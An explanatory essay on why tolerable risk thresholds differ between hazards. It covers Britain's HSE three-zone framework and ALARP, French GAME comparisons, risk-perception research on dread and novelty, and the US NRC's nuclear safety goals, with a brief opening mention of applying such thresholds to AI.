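# Why tolerable risk thresholds differ between hazards, and what that means for AI

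## What a tolerable risk threshold is

A tolerable risk threshold is the level of risk above which a regulator, a company or the public will not let an activity continue unchanged. Governments apply such thresholds to nuclear plants, aircraft, chemical works and cancer-causing substances, and there are now proposals to apply them to the most capable AI models.

Thresholds differ widely even where the harm is the same. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, holds that no substantial group of workers should face a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000. It also advises planning authorities to refuse most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's yearly chance of death would exceed 1 in 100,000, a limit a hundred times stricter. Both limits appear in HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

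HSE's answer is partly about money, because refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs little, while making an existing site safer can cost a great deal. It is also partly about choice, because people often take high risks voluntarily but are much less tolerant of risks that others impose on them and that they can't control. The miner is also paid for taking the risk, while the householder may get no benefit from the chemical plant.

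### Statistical risk and perceived risk

Statistical risk is the chance of harm that analysts estimate from records, tests or models. In Great Britain in the late 1990s, gas fires, gas explosions and carbon monoxide poisoning killed about 1 person in 1.5 million each year. Perceived risk is how risky people judge a hazard to be. Gas deaths still troubled the public despite the low average risk, especially when a landlord had skipped a cheap safety check, so HSE stepped up enforcement. Psychologists attribute much of the gap between statistical and perceived risk to dread (how catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable and imposed a hazard seems) and novelty (how new, unobservable and poorly understood it seems, and how delayed its effects seem).

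Statistical estimates of risk depend partly on judgement, so public perceptions that differ from them are not necessarily mistaken. For accidents that have never happened, analysts have no deaths to count. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) puts the yearly chance of an air crash killing 500 or more people in Britain at about 1 in 1,000. No such crash had occurred there, so the analysts scaled the figure down from world experience. Some social scientists go further and argue that no single "true" risk exists, because somebody has to decide which harms to count and how to weigh them. HSE took this argument seriously in 2001, though it kept risk assessment at the centre of its decisions.

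### Individual risk and societal risk

Individual risk is the chance per year that a hazard kills a given person. The figure means little unless we know who that person is. HSE pointed out that the risk of dying in a hang-glider, averaged over the whole nation, is of no use to a hang-glider pilot. Analysts therefore usually calculate the risk for a hypothetical person in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as a child who never leaves the house nearest to a nuclear site.

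Societal risk is the chance per year of accidents that kill many people at once. When HSE wrote about nuclear power, chemical accidents that killed 100 or more people were happening somewhere in the world about once every four years.

The two measures can point in opposite directions. Suppose that a chemical works has a serious gas leak once in 2,000 years on average. Ten small estates surround it, each with 60 residents, and every leak drifts over one of the ten, with equal chances, and kills everyone there. The individual risk to a resident is 1/2,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 20,000 a year. That is within HSE's limit for members of the public, which is 1 in 10,000. But the chance of an accident that kills 60 people is 1 in 2,000 a year, and HSE regards an accident with 50 or more deaths at a single major site as intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. The works passes one test and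 fails the other. (Regulators usually draw societal limits on an F-N curve, a graph of how often accidents kill N or more people.)

According to HSE, 60 deaths in one night should weigh more than 60 deaths scattered over the years because a large accident does damage beyond the deaths. It disrupts a whole district and raises questions about who was responsible for safety, which single deaths seldom do.

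### The three zones

HSE's framework began with nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should tolerate. HSE did so in 1988, and in 2001 it extended the scheme to every hazard under its main safety law. The scheme has three zones, with these yearly chances of death as boundaries:

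| Zone | Workers | Members of the public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, save in exceptional cases |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | below 1 in a million | Keep precautions up; usually no further action |

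"Tolerable" and "acceptable" mean different things here, following HSE's usage. An acceptable risk is one that people are prepared to take more or less as it is. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly, while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible. Society can tolerate a risk in this sense even if some of the people who bear it object.

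HSE took the numbers from risks that people in Britain already ran. A yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group of workers ordinarily faced, including coalface miners, roofworkers and offshore oil crews. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. HSE judged that the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter, or 1 in 10,000, which it noted happened to match the average risk of dying in traffic. One in a million was roughly the risk of electrocution at home, which does not lead people to change how they live.

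Inferring which risks people accept from the risks they live with is called revealed preference. Its weakness is that it can't distinguish between putting up with a risk and thinking it reasonable. A roofworker may put up with a 1 in 1,000 risk because they need the money, even if they don't think the risk is reasonable.

The upper limits also matter less in practice than they appear to. In 1999/2000 the death rate in British construction was about 1 in 21,000 a year, far below the limit for workers. HSE concedes that the limits "rarely bite", partly because they were based on the activities that are hardest to control. After a public inquiry into the proposed Hinkley Point C station, HSE adopted a stricter benchmark for new nuclear stations of 1 in 100,000 for any member of the public, reasoning that a new plant could broadly meet it.

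Public concern can also decide how a hazard is regulated, even when the measured risk is low. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run certain adventure activities. The public consultation favoured licences, although the record showed a low risk of death and Britain normally reserves licensing for hazards such as explosives, nuclear installations and some work with asbestos.

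### As low as reasonably practicable

The framework is used mostly for risks in the middle zone, which must be kept "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Whoever creates such a risk must keep reducing it until the next step would take money, time and trouble grossly disproportionate to the gain. The test comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, in which the court weighed the risk against what it would take to avert it.

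Suppose a safety barrier would cut the yearly risk of death for 500 workers from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000. It would prevent 500 × 1/10,000 = 0.05 deaths a year. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so the benefit is worth about £50,000 a year. (The £1 million means that an average person would pay about £10 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, not that anyone's life has a price.) If costs and benefits were weighed equally, the barrier would be required at any cost up to £50,000 a year. ALARP can require it at a higher cost, because the duty deliberately favours safety. HSE sets no fixed multiple for gross disproportion in either document, but it expects proportionately more effort as a risk approaches the upper limit. Whether the particular firm can afford the barrier is irrelevant.

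Few employers do this calculation. HSE normally starts from established good practice and assumes that whoever adopted it struck the right balance at the time.

Critics, lately mostly from the nuclear industry, say the phrase "reasonably practicable" is too loose. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which reviewed British nuclear regulation for the government, reported in its interim findings that the current interpretation of the phrase encourages risk aversion and adds cost and delay. Its final report urged the government to set a national standard of tolerable risk itself instead of leaving this to individual regulators, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The government has accepted all the recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. Guidance for nuclear operators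 in the UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025) already states that ALARP does not mean removing risk at any cost. HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but says it does not intend to change the principles of the three-zone framework.

### Three ways to fix a limit

The upper boundary of HSE's framework is an absolute number. The argument for such a limit is that fairness entitles everyone to a certain level of protection, however profitable the activity that endangers them. HSE also records the standard complaint that such limits push analysts towards worst-case assumptions, so the estimates overstate the risk and people pay too much for the protection they get.

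A regulator can instead weigh cost against benefit, as ALARP does with a bias toward safety. This directs money to where it saves the most lives. Used alone, though, the method sets no upper limit on the risk a person can face. If a precaution is expensive enough and few people are in danger, it can justify leaving those few at a very high risk. HSE therefore also sets a fixed limit that applies whatever the costs and benefits.

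The remaining method compares a new system with existing ones. French railway engineers call their version GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"). *Global Railway Review* describes it as requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent reference system. French law uses a nearly identical phrase, "globally at least equivalent" (GAME). According to STRMTG, the state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, a 2003 decree imposed this requirement on urban guided transport. The transport code now applies it to automated road transport as well.

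In the road version, much depends on the choice of comparison, and STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) sets rules for it. The reference system must have run for at least two years with a good record. It should also be of the same type, so in principle an automated system is compared with another automated system. "Globally" means that a strength in one part can offset a weakness in another, if the builder can justify the trade. But the builder may not count lives saved by travellers switching from ordinary road vehicles to the new service. The builder must also take into account any improvements in technical standards since the reference system was designed.

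A regulator that compares a new system with an older one doesn't have to say how many deaths are tolerable. But this method carries over the older system's level of safety, good or bad, and can't be used when nothing comparable exists. In that case, the French code allows a dedicated safety study instead.

### Per year, per flight, per lifetime

Limits for different hazards come in different units, such as risk per year, per lifetime, per hour of operation or per rocket launch. Comparing them means little until the units match.

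HSE's figures for dangerous sports show how to convert a risk per outing into a risk per year. Around 2000, hang-gliding in England and Wales killed 1 person per 116,000 flights, and HSE assumed that a pilot made 50 flights a year. The yearly risk was therefore 50/116,000, or about 1 in 2,300. Rock climbing killed 1 person per 320,000 climbs, which at 20 climbs a year gives a yearly risk of 1 in 16,000. Hang-gliding was a little under three times as deadly as climbing per outing, but about seven times as deadly per year because the pilots went out more often.

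Multiplying an annual risk by the number of years roughly gives the lifetime risk, as long as the risk stays small. A worker whose risk is at HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000 a year has about a 4 per cent chance of being killed by the job over a 40-year career.

The unit also affects how much risk a limit allows as an activity grows. If a limit applies to each launch, ten times as many launches can bring ten times as many expected deaths without anyone breaking it. A limit on the yearly risk to a person living nearby requires each launch to become safer as the number of launches rises.

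## Experiments on dread, control and novelty

HSE tolerates a higher risk for workers than for the public partly because workers have some choice about the risks they run. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared activities with similar benefits and concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk when they take it voluntarily, as skiers do, than when others impose it on them, as with food preservatives. Later writers often quoted the figure without Starr's caveats.

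### What accident records reveal

Starr relied on revealed preference. He assumed that society had found, by trial and error, a nearly optimal balance between the risk and benefit of each familiar activity, and that this balance could be inferred from national accident records. He also assumed that these preferences would last long enough to guide decisions about new technology. For several activities, he estimated the risk of death and the yearly benefit in dollars to each person involved, then plotted one against the other. At the same level of benefit, the risk from involuntary activities was about a thousand times lower than the risk from voluntary ones. In both groups, risk seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit. Miners' accident rates seemed to rise with their wages in the same way.

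Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted curves to Starr's data points and found that risk did not rise with the cube of the benefit for either voluntary or involuntary activities. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned natural hazards no benefit, so that point's position along the benefit axis was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen fitted only the other three points, risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit.

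With these exponents, the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk changes with the benefit instead of staying at 1,000. If voluntary risk grows as B^1.8 and involuntary risk as B^6, where B is the benefit, the ratio falls as 1/B^4.2. A ratio of 1,000 at one level of benefit would fall to 1 once the benefit was about five times larger, and beyond that people would seem to accept more risk when they had no choice. Otway and Cohen called any numerical ratio speculative, though they agreed that choice and personal control seem to matter. They also had little confidence in their own exponents, because moving a single data point would change them a great deal.

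Starr's data points depended on debatable assumptions. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much national income would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen instead used the output of the whole electricity, gas and sanitation industry and got about $100. For the miners, they subtracted $2 an hour as ordinary pay and treated only the rest as compensation for danger. The cubic relationship then became roughly linear.

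The method had another weakness, which better data would not have fixed. Accident records show how many people died, but not how dangerous people thought the activity was when they took it up. If they misjudged the risk, their behaviour is weak evidence of the risk they would knowingly accept.

### Asking people what they would accept

The alternative is to ask people directly, a method called expressed preference. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues did this in their 1978 paper *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* They recruited 76 people through the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation whose members they described as generally liberal and environmentally minded. The participants judged 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, bicycles, smoking, handguns and nuclear power.

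Some participants rated only the benefits to society and others only the risk of dying. They gave the lowest item on their list a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a risk score of 200 meant that a participant judged an activity 20 times as risky as the safest one. Everyone then said whether each activity was too risky, acceptable, or safer than it needed to be, and if it was too risky, how many times safer it would have to become. The instructions defined an acceptable level as one where further safety would not be worth its cost, which is close to an economist's definition.

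Finally, participants rated every activity on nine seven-point scales:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- whether skill or care can avert the harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread
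- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

In half of the judgements, people considered the activity too risky, and in only 10 per cent did they think it could be riskier. This is a problem for Starr's method, which takes existing risks as a sign of what people accept. The riskier people thought an activity was, the more they wanted its risk cut. Perceived risk had no clear relation to perceived benefit. But the researchers also calculated an "acceptable" level of risk by dividing each activity's perceived risk by the number of times safer people wanted it to be. This level rose modestly with perceived benefit (the correlations were 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups), which supported Starr's idea that people tolerate more risk for more benefit.

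The nine ratings were strongly correlated. When people rated an activity as involuntary, for instance, they usually also rated it as uncontrollable and poorly understood. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions that can reproduce such correlations, and two dimensions were enough. The first combined the involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable and new qualities, and accounted for 59 per cent of the variation. The second accounted for 21 per cent and depended mainly on how likely a mishap was to be fatal, with smaller contributions from gut-level dread and large death tolls.

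These became the factors now known as novelty and dread, but lack of control moved from novelty to dread in later surveys that covered more qualities and hazards. By 1987, Slovic's group had also added an unequal split of risks and benefits to dread, and harm that people can't observe to novelty. Slovic's *Perception of risk*, published in *Science* that year, argued that regulators need to understand how people think about risk, since well-intended policies may otherwise fail.

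### Why experts and the public disagreed about nuclear power

The same group of psychologists put the list of 30 activities to students, to members of a business and professional club, and to experts in risk assessment. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, give the rankings, of which these are a selection (1 is the riskiest):

| Activity | League of Women Voters | Students | Business club | Experts |
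|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' judgements of risk followed estimated yearly deaths so closely that experts seemed to treat the two as the same thing, according to *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 article by the group. Lay people's judgements followed the death counts only loosely. They gave fairly sensible estimates of yearly deaths when the researchers asked for them, so ignorance of the counts doesn't explain the difference. Lay people seem to have meant something broader than yearly deaths by "risk".

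For nuclear power, the broader meaning was largely the possibility of a disaster. The researchers asked participants how many people each activity would kill in an average year, and how many times more people it would kill in a disastrous year. Almost 40 per cent expected more than 10,000 nuclear deaths in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and it put the odds against such an accident in the coming year at about 2 million to 1. Participants also rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of nearly all the nine scales.

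Some of the public's judgements were plainly wrong. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study of 41 causes of death in which people thought accidents killed as many Americans as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. They also wrongly thought murder was more common than death from diabetes. People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, and vivid deaths are easier to remember. The two newspapers the researchers examined had a similar bias. They ran about three times as many articles on murders as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people.

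This could inflate fear of reactor accidents, since even a reassuring talk about the ways waste might leak gives the audience more to imagine. But the experts could be wrong too. Like HSE's figure for air crashes, the probability of a major reactor accident rested partly on judgement, and Slovic and colleagues pointed out that experts relying on judgement are often overconfident. In one test, seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range that should have had an even chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. A review of the Reactor Safety Study likewise concluded that the study had understated its uncertainty.

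Fear of radiation can't be the whole explanation either, because the same people worried little about diagnostic X-rays. Slovic and colleagues suspected that people dreaded nuclear power partly because they associated it with nuclear weapons.

### Voluntary exposure, control and novelty

A hazard can have any of these qualities without the others, though people often treat them as one. Exposure is voluntary if you could have declined it, and you have control if your own skill or care can protect you once you are exposed. Airline passengers choose to fly, but can do nothing about how the plane is flown. A hazard can also be familiar even if you can't control it. Surgery is old and well understood, but a patient on the operating table has almost no control.

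In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 survey almost unchanged with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The table below shows some of their average ratings. The first four columns of numbers use a scale from 1 to 7. In the last column, a figure below 1 means that people would have accepted more risk. That column gives ranges because the people who had rated risks and those who had rated benefits answered separately.

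| Activity | Involuntary | Controllable | Old | Gut-level dread | Perceived risk | Times safer it should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.1 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 64 | 2.5–2.7 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.9 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 34 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Surgery | 4.0 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 45 | 2.6–3.4 |
| Motor vehicles | 3.0 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 50 | 4.7–7.9 |
| Handguns | 2.8 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 77 | 1.0–1.1 |
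| Smoking | 1.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 2.7 | 56 | 1.0–1.3 |
| Skiing | 1.6 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 2.2 | 29 | 7.1–12.1 |
| Food colouring | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 17 | 2.8–3.0 |

The last column needs some caution, because a few extreme answers probably explain the figure of 12.1 for skiing. If even half of the 33 people who had rated risks thought skiing was acceptable as it was, the others must have wanted it about 150 times safer on average to produce that figure.

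In the older surveys, Slovic and colleagues found that perceived risk across the 30 activities had almost no correlation with voluntariness (−0.05), control (−0.07) or familiarity (0.05). It correlated strongly with ratings of gut-level dread (0.68) and of the chance that a mishap would be fatal (0.71).

The 2013 data gave a different result. Fox-Glassman and Weber estimated the effect of each quality with the other eight held constant. Each point towards "involuntary" added about 10 points of perceived risk, and each point towards "new" added about 14. Each point towards "controllable" added about 15, the opposite of what most people would expect. They noted that people knowingly take on several of the activities with the highest perceived risk, such as smoking, police work and driving. I hesitate to conclude from this that control makes things seem riskier, because the calculation has only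 30 activities and nine qualities that overlap heavily (the correlation between involuntary and controllable was −0.80), so a few activities could change the result.

There is less evidence on what level of risk people call acceptable. Starr attributed nearly all of the difference between hazards to whether exposure was voluntary. According to Slovic and colleagues, later surveys suggest that control, familiarity, knowledge, fairness and the potential for catastrophe also affect how much risk people will accept for a given benefit. Fox-Glassman and Weber tested only the two combined factors, dread and novelty, which together explained about a fifth of the variation in acceptable risk. Greater novelty went with a lower acceptable level, while dread had no statistically significant effect. They did not estimate separate effects for voluntariness, control and newness.

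Their measure of acceptable risk has a flaw, though. It divides an activity's perceived risk by the number of times safer people want the activity to be. In 2013, two-thirds of the answers were that the risk was already acceptable, and for those answers the "acceptable" level is the same as the perceived one. Handguns therefore have the highest acceptable risk on the list, which may show only that the participants didn't expect or want the law to change.

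Novelty has a clearer effect on how people react to accidents. Slovic and colleagues asked 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents. Some had a familiar cause, as when a bus skidded on ice and killed 27 people. Others suggested a wider problem, as when a reactor partly melted down, killing one person but releasing no radiation outside the plant. The women's ratings of grief and suffering followed the number of deaths, but their ratings of how worried they would be and how much effort an investigation deserved depended on whether the accident revealed something new about the danger.

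In a follow-up, 78 students considered accidents that killed one or two people in each of 30 activities, and rated how much each accident would serve as a warning of worse to come. These ratings correlated 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with novelty, and 0.92 with the two combined. Slovic and colleagues concluded that no formula based only on the number of deaths can measure an accident's effect on society. This is a problem for F-N curves, which measure an accident's harm only by the number of deaths.

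### Whether the two factors hold up

People ranked hazards in much the same order in 2013 as in 1978. The rank correlation between the two years was 0.83 for perceived risk and 0.91 for perceived benefit, even though the participants were different kinds of people. But only 26 per cent of the judgements in 2013 were that an activity was too risky, down from 50 per cent in 1978. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the most likely reason is that many of the activities had become safer, but the two samples were small and recruited differently, so the comparison is rough.

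The factors themselves had changed. Dread now included involuntary exposure and lack of control, and its share of the variation had grown from 21 to 37 per cent. Nuclear power was still the most dreaded item, but it had fallen to tenth place on novelty. Perceived risk rose with dread but fell with novelty, partly because the items in this list that scored high on novelty tended to be things like food colouring, which people know little about but don't expect to kill them.

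A list of 30 items can shape the result in this way, so a much longer list is a better test. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk on the same nine qualities, a data set called the Basel Risk Norms. One dimension, resembling dread, dominated and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The next dimension explained barely more than the third, fourth or fifth, and it did not match novelty. Some qualities that should have belonged to novelty, including newness, were related at least as strongly to the dread-like dimension.

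The nine ratings still predicted average perceived risk very well. Hussain and colleagues fitted a model to most of the hazards, and it explained 82 per cent of the variation among the rest. So what people think a hazard is like matters a good deal, even if two factors are too few to describe it.

Researchers at the State University of New York at Buffalo looked in detail at COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each in *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026). Across these four hazards, gut-level dread, catastrophic impact and fatal consequences always formed one factor, dread, and being unknown to the public and to scientists formed another, novelty. But for two of the hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor, though they had belonged to novelty in 1978 and to dread in 2013. It seems safest to measure them separately from dread and novelty, and not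 to assume that people dread any hazard they can't control.

### Feelings about a hazard

Some psychologists think that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing from their overall good or bad feeling about it, and seldom weigh its qualities one by one. They call this the affect heuristic. It predicts that someone who likes nuclear power will rate it as both useful and safe, while someone who dislikes it will rate it as useless and dangerous.

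The averages from 1978 and 2013 don't show this pattern, since perceived risk and benefit were unrelated across the 30 activities. But averages can hide differences between people. Tiemann and Tiemann studied individuals in 1983 and found one group who saw the high-benefit activities as low in risk and the low-benefit ones as high in risk, as the affect heuristic predicts. Another group saw some activities as both risky and highly beneficial. The heuristic therefore seems to describe some people better than others.

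Hussain and colleagues found further signs that feelings matter. When they added data on free associations, the words that come to mind when people see a cue word, to the nine ratings, the share of variation that the model explained rose from 82 to 91 per cent. The nine ratings had missed some emotional information and some information about how common or familiar the words were.

### Averages and individuals

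The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that figures like these make the theory look stronger than it is, because researchers average many people's answers before looking for correlations. Averaging removes the disagreement between people, which is much of what a theory of risk perception ought to explain.

The effect can be large. Suppose that two ratings of a hazard share a common part, with a variance of 1 across hazards, and that each has a random personal part with a variance of 4. The correlation between the two ratings in individual answers is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so one rating explains 4 per cent of the variation in the other. If the ratings are averaged over 95 people, the variance of the personal part shrinks to 4/95, or about 0.04. The correlation rises to 0.96, and one rating explains 92 per cent of the variation in the other, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

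Slovic and colleagues used their own data from 95 lay people to test whether correlations across hazards also hold across individuals. When they compared the average ratings of different hazards, gut-level dread and perceived risk had a correlation of 0.68. When they took one hazard at a time and tested whether the people who dreaded it more also thought it riskier, the average correlation was only 0.19. The correlation between perceived risk and the chance of a fatal outcome fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and the correlations for voluntariness, control and familiarity were near zero in both analyses.

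Slovic and colleagues gave several reasons why relationships that appear in averaged ratings can be hard to see in individual ones. People make careless mistakes and use rating scales differently, and averaging reduces the effect of both. Agreement can also hide a relationship. If everyone dreads nuclear power equally, dread can't explain why some people think it riskier than others do, even if dread is why they all think it risky. Gardner and colleagues had sought out people who disagreed, including environmental campaigners, car-wash attendants and nuclear engineers. Among these 367 people, many of the relationships found across hazards also appeared for nuclear power alone. Slovic and colleagues still described the support from their own individual data as "modest".

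Sjöberg's objection is right about individuals, and Fox-Glassman and Weber accept that averaged data probably exaggerate how consistent each person is. The objection matters less for explaining why the public as a whole wants one hazard regulated more strictly than another. A regulator sets one limit for everybody, and averages are a reasonable guide to the pressure it will face, though they poorly predict what any particular neighbour of a plant would accept.

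### The cultural theory of risk

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people fear the hazards that threaten their preferred way of organising society. On this account, egalitarians worry about technologies that big corporations run, while people who prize free markets worry more about the regulation of those technologies. Douglas and Wildavsky complained that the psychologists concentrated on what goes on in people's heads and ignored the social processes that determine which risks a society fears. Otway and Thomas went further and argued that disputes over risk are really about which institutions deserve to make decisions and who gets the benefits and the hazards.

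The psychologists' own surveys give some support to this. The business club ranked nuclear power 8th in risk, pesticides 15th and spray cans 23rd, while the League of Women Voters ranked them 1st, 9th and 14th. Yet *Rating the Risks* reports that the groups, including the experts, gave quite similar average ratings on the nine qualities. If they saw nuclear power's qualities in much the same way, those qualities alone can't explain why they disagreed about its risk. Political outlook is one plausible explanation, though the samples were small and the groups differed in other ways too.

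Slovic and colleagues replied that knowing how people think about risk is useful for policy even if it can't settle every question, and that their research could challenge political assumptions as well as reinforce them. Cultural theory also doesn't readily explain much of their data. All three lay groups, whatever their politics, ranked handguns and motorcycles near the top for risk and vaccinations and home appliances near the bottom. Ratings of dread are better suited to explaining why most people fear a reactor more than an X-ray machine, while cultural theory is better suited to explaining why two people disagree about the same reactor.

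## Nuclear power and the one-tenth of one per cent rule

In the surveys of the late 1970s, lay people ranked nuclear power as far riskier than experts did. In the same years, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors, was trying to decide how safe a reactor should be. The safety goals it adopted in 1986 set limits by comparison with ordinary dangers. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to either its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident or their risk of dying of cancer.

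### From Three Mile Island to the safety goals

American law requires "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear hazards, and Congress left the regulator to decide what that means. For two decades regulators did so without estimating probabilities. They imagined certain severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and required several layers of protection. The NRC's history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) notes that nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk from an American reactor until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

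Some engineers proposed limits anyway. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, suggested to Congress that a serious accident, meaning one about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

In March 1979 a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes melted about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, and the accident caused no known deaths. But a presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry both recommended that the NRC explain more clearly what level of safety it was aiming for.

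The advisory committee drafted trial goals in 1980, using coal as a yardstick. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which is slightly more electricity than a large reactor makes in a year. For the same output, it proposed that a nuclear plant should cause at most 10 delayed deaths from cancer, and preferably fewer than two. The limits on early deaths, from high doses of radiation soon after an accident, were five times stricter.

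The committee also gave extra weight to large accidents. It raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people counted as 1,000^1.2, or about 4,000 "equivalent" deaths. Plant owners would have to spend up to $5 million to avert each equivalent death, against $1 million for a delayed cancer death. The spending limit for averting each actual death in a 1,000-death accident was therefore about 20 times the limit for a delayed cancer death. The committee thought American society might be willing to pay more for reactor safety than for safety elsewhere.

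The NRC issued provisional goals in 1983, tested them, and adopted the final version in August 1986, about three months after the Chernobyl disaster. It kept the idea of a numerical goal but left out the extra weight for large accidents.

### The two goals in numbers

The first goal covers early deaths from reactor accidents, among people living within a mile of the plant's boundary. The second covers fatal cancers from the plant's operation, including accidents, among people within ten miles. American death rates from around 1980 turn the two percentages into yearly risks:

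| Step | Accidental death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| US deaths in 1980 | about 106,000 | about 417,000 |
| Divided by 227 million people | 4.7 in 10,000 | 18 in 10,000 |
| Rounded | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| One-tenth of one per cent of that | 5 in 10 million (1 in 2 million) | 2 in a million (1 in 500,000) |

Together the goals allow an added risk of about 2.5 in a million a year, which is one-fortieth of the British limit for members of the public. But HSE's limit is a ceiling on the risk to a hypothetical person who is unusually exposed, whereas the NRC's goals are targets for the average person living near a plant. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a draft revision that the NRC's executive director put to the commissioners, points out that the 1986 statement was not a regulation, though it influenced many regulatory decisions. A plant that missed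 a goal would therefore not automatically be breaking the law. The NRC uses the statement mainly to judge whether a new safety requirement for existing plants is worth imposing.

The 0.1 per cent figure was a judgement. Many in the industry thought 1 per cent more appropriate, and the NRC said a plant could exceed 0.1 per cent without necessarily adding a significant risk.

Tying a limit to other dangers also has the odd effect of loosening the limit when those dangers grow. In 2023 about 223,000 Americans died in accidents, many of them from drug overdoses, a rate of 6.7 in 10,000. If the NRC had updated its calculation, its limit would now allow reactors to be a third more dangerous than in 1986 because more people were dying of overdoses. In practice, NRC guidance has kept the old limit of 5 in 10 million.

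### From health goals to engineering targets

Engineers can't measure a neighbour's risk of death directly, so they estimate it with probabilistic risk assessment. They list the faults that could start an accident, multiply the yearly chance of each by the chance that the backup systems also fail, and add up the results. This gives the frequency of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and begins to break down or melt. They then work out how often the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, would also fail and release a large amount of radioactive material before the neighbours could leave. The NRC calls this a large early release.

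It uses benchmarks of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years and one large early release per 100,000. The two are consistent if the containment holds in nine out of ten core-damage accidents.

NUREG-1860, an NRC staff study from 2007, showed how these benchmarks relate to the health goals. Drawing on earlier risk studies of real plants, the staff put the chance that a large early release would kill a given person within a mile at about 3 in 100. The yearly risk is then 1/100,000 × 3/100, or 3 in 10 million, within the goal of 5 in 10 million. For cancer, they assumed pessimistically that every core-damage accident would cause a large release, and that each release would give a person within ten miles a 4 in 1,000 chance of a fatal cancer. The yearly risk is then 1/10,000 × 4/1,000, or 4 in 10 million, a fifth of the cancer goal.

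In 1986 the NRC also proposed a stricter guideline of one large release in a million reactor-years. Its staff spent several years trying to define a "large release", found that the guideline would be much stricter than the health goals required, and dropped it in 1993.

The worldwide accident record is somewhat worse than the core-damage benchmark. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the three best-known accidents destroyed or badly damaged five cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one core per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 6,700 or so. There have been too few accidents to tell whether American plants meet the benchmark, and one of them involved a Soviet design that no Western regulator would have licensed.

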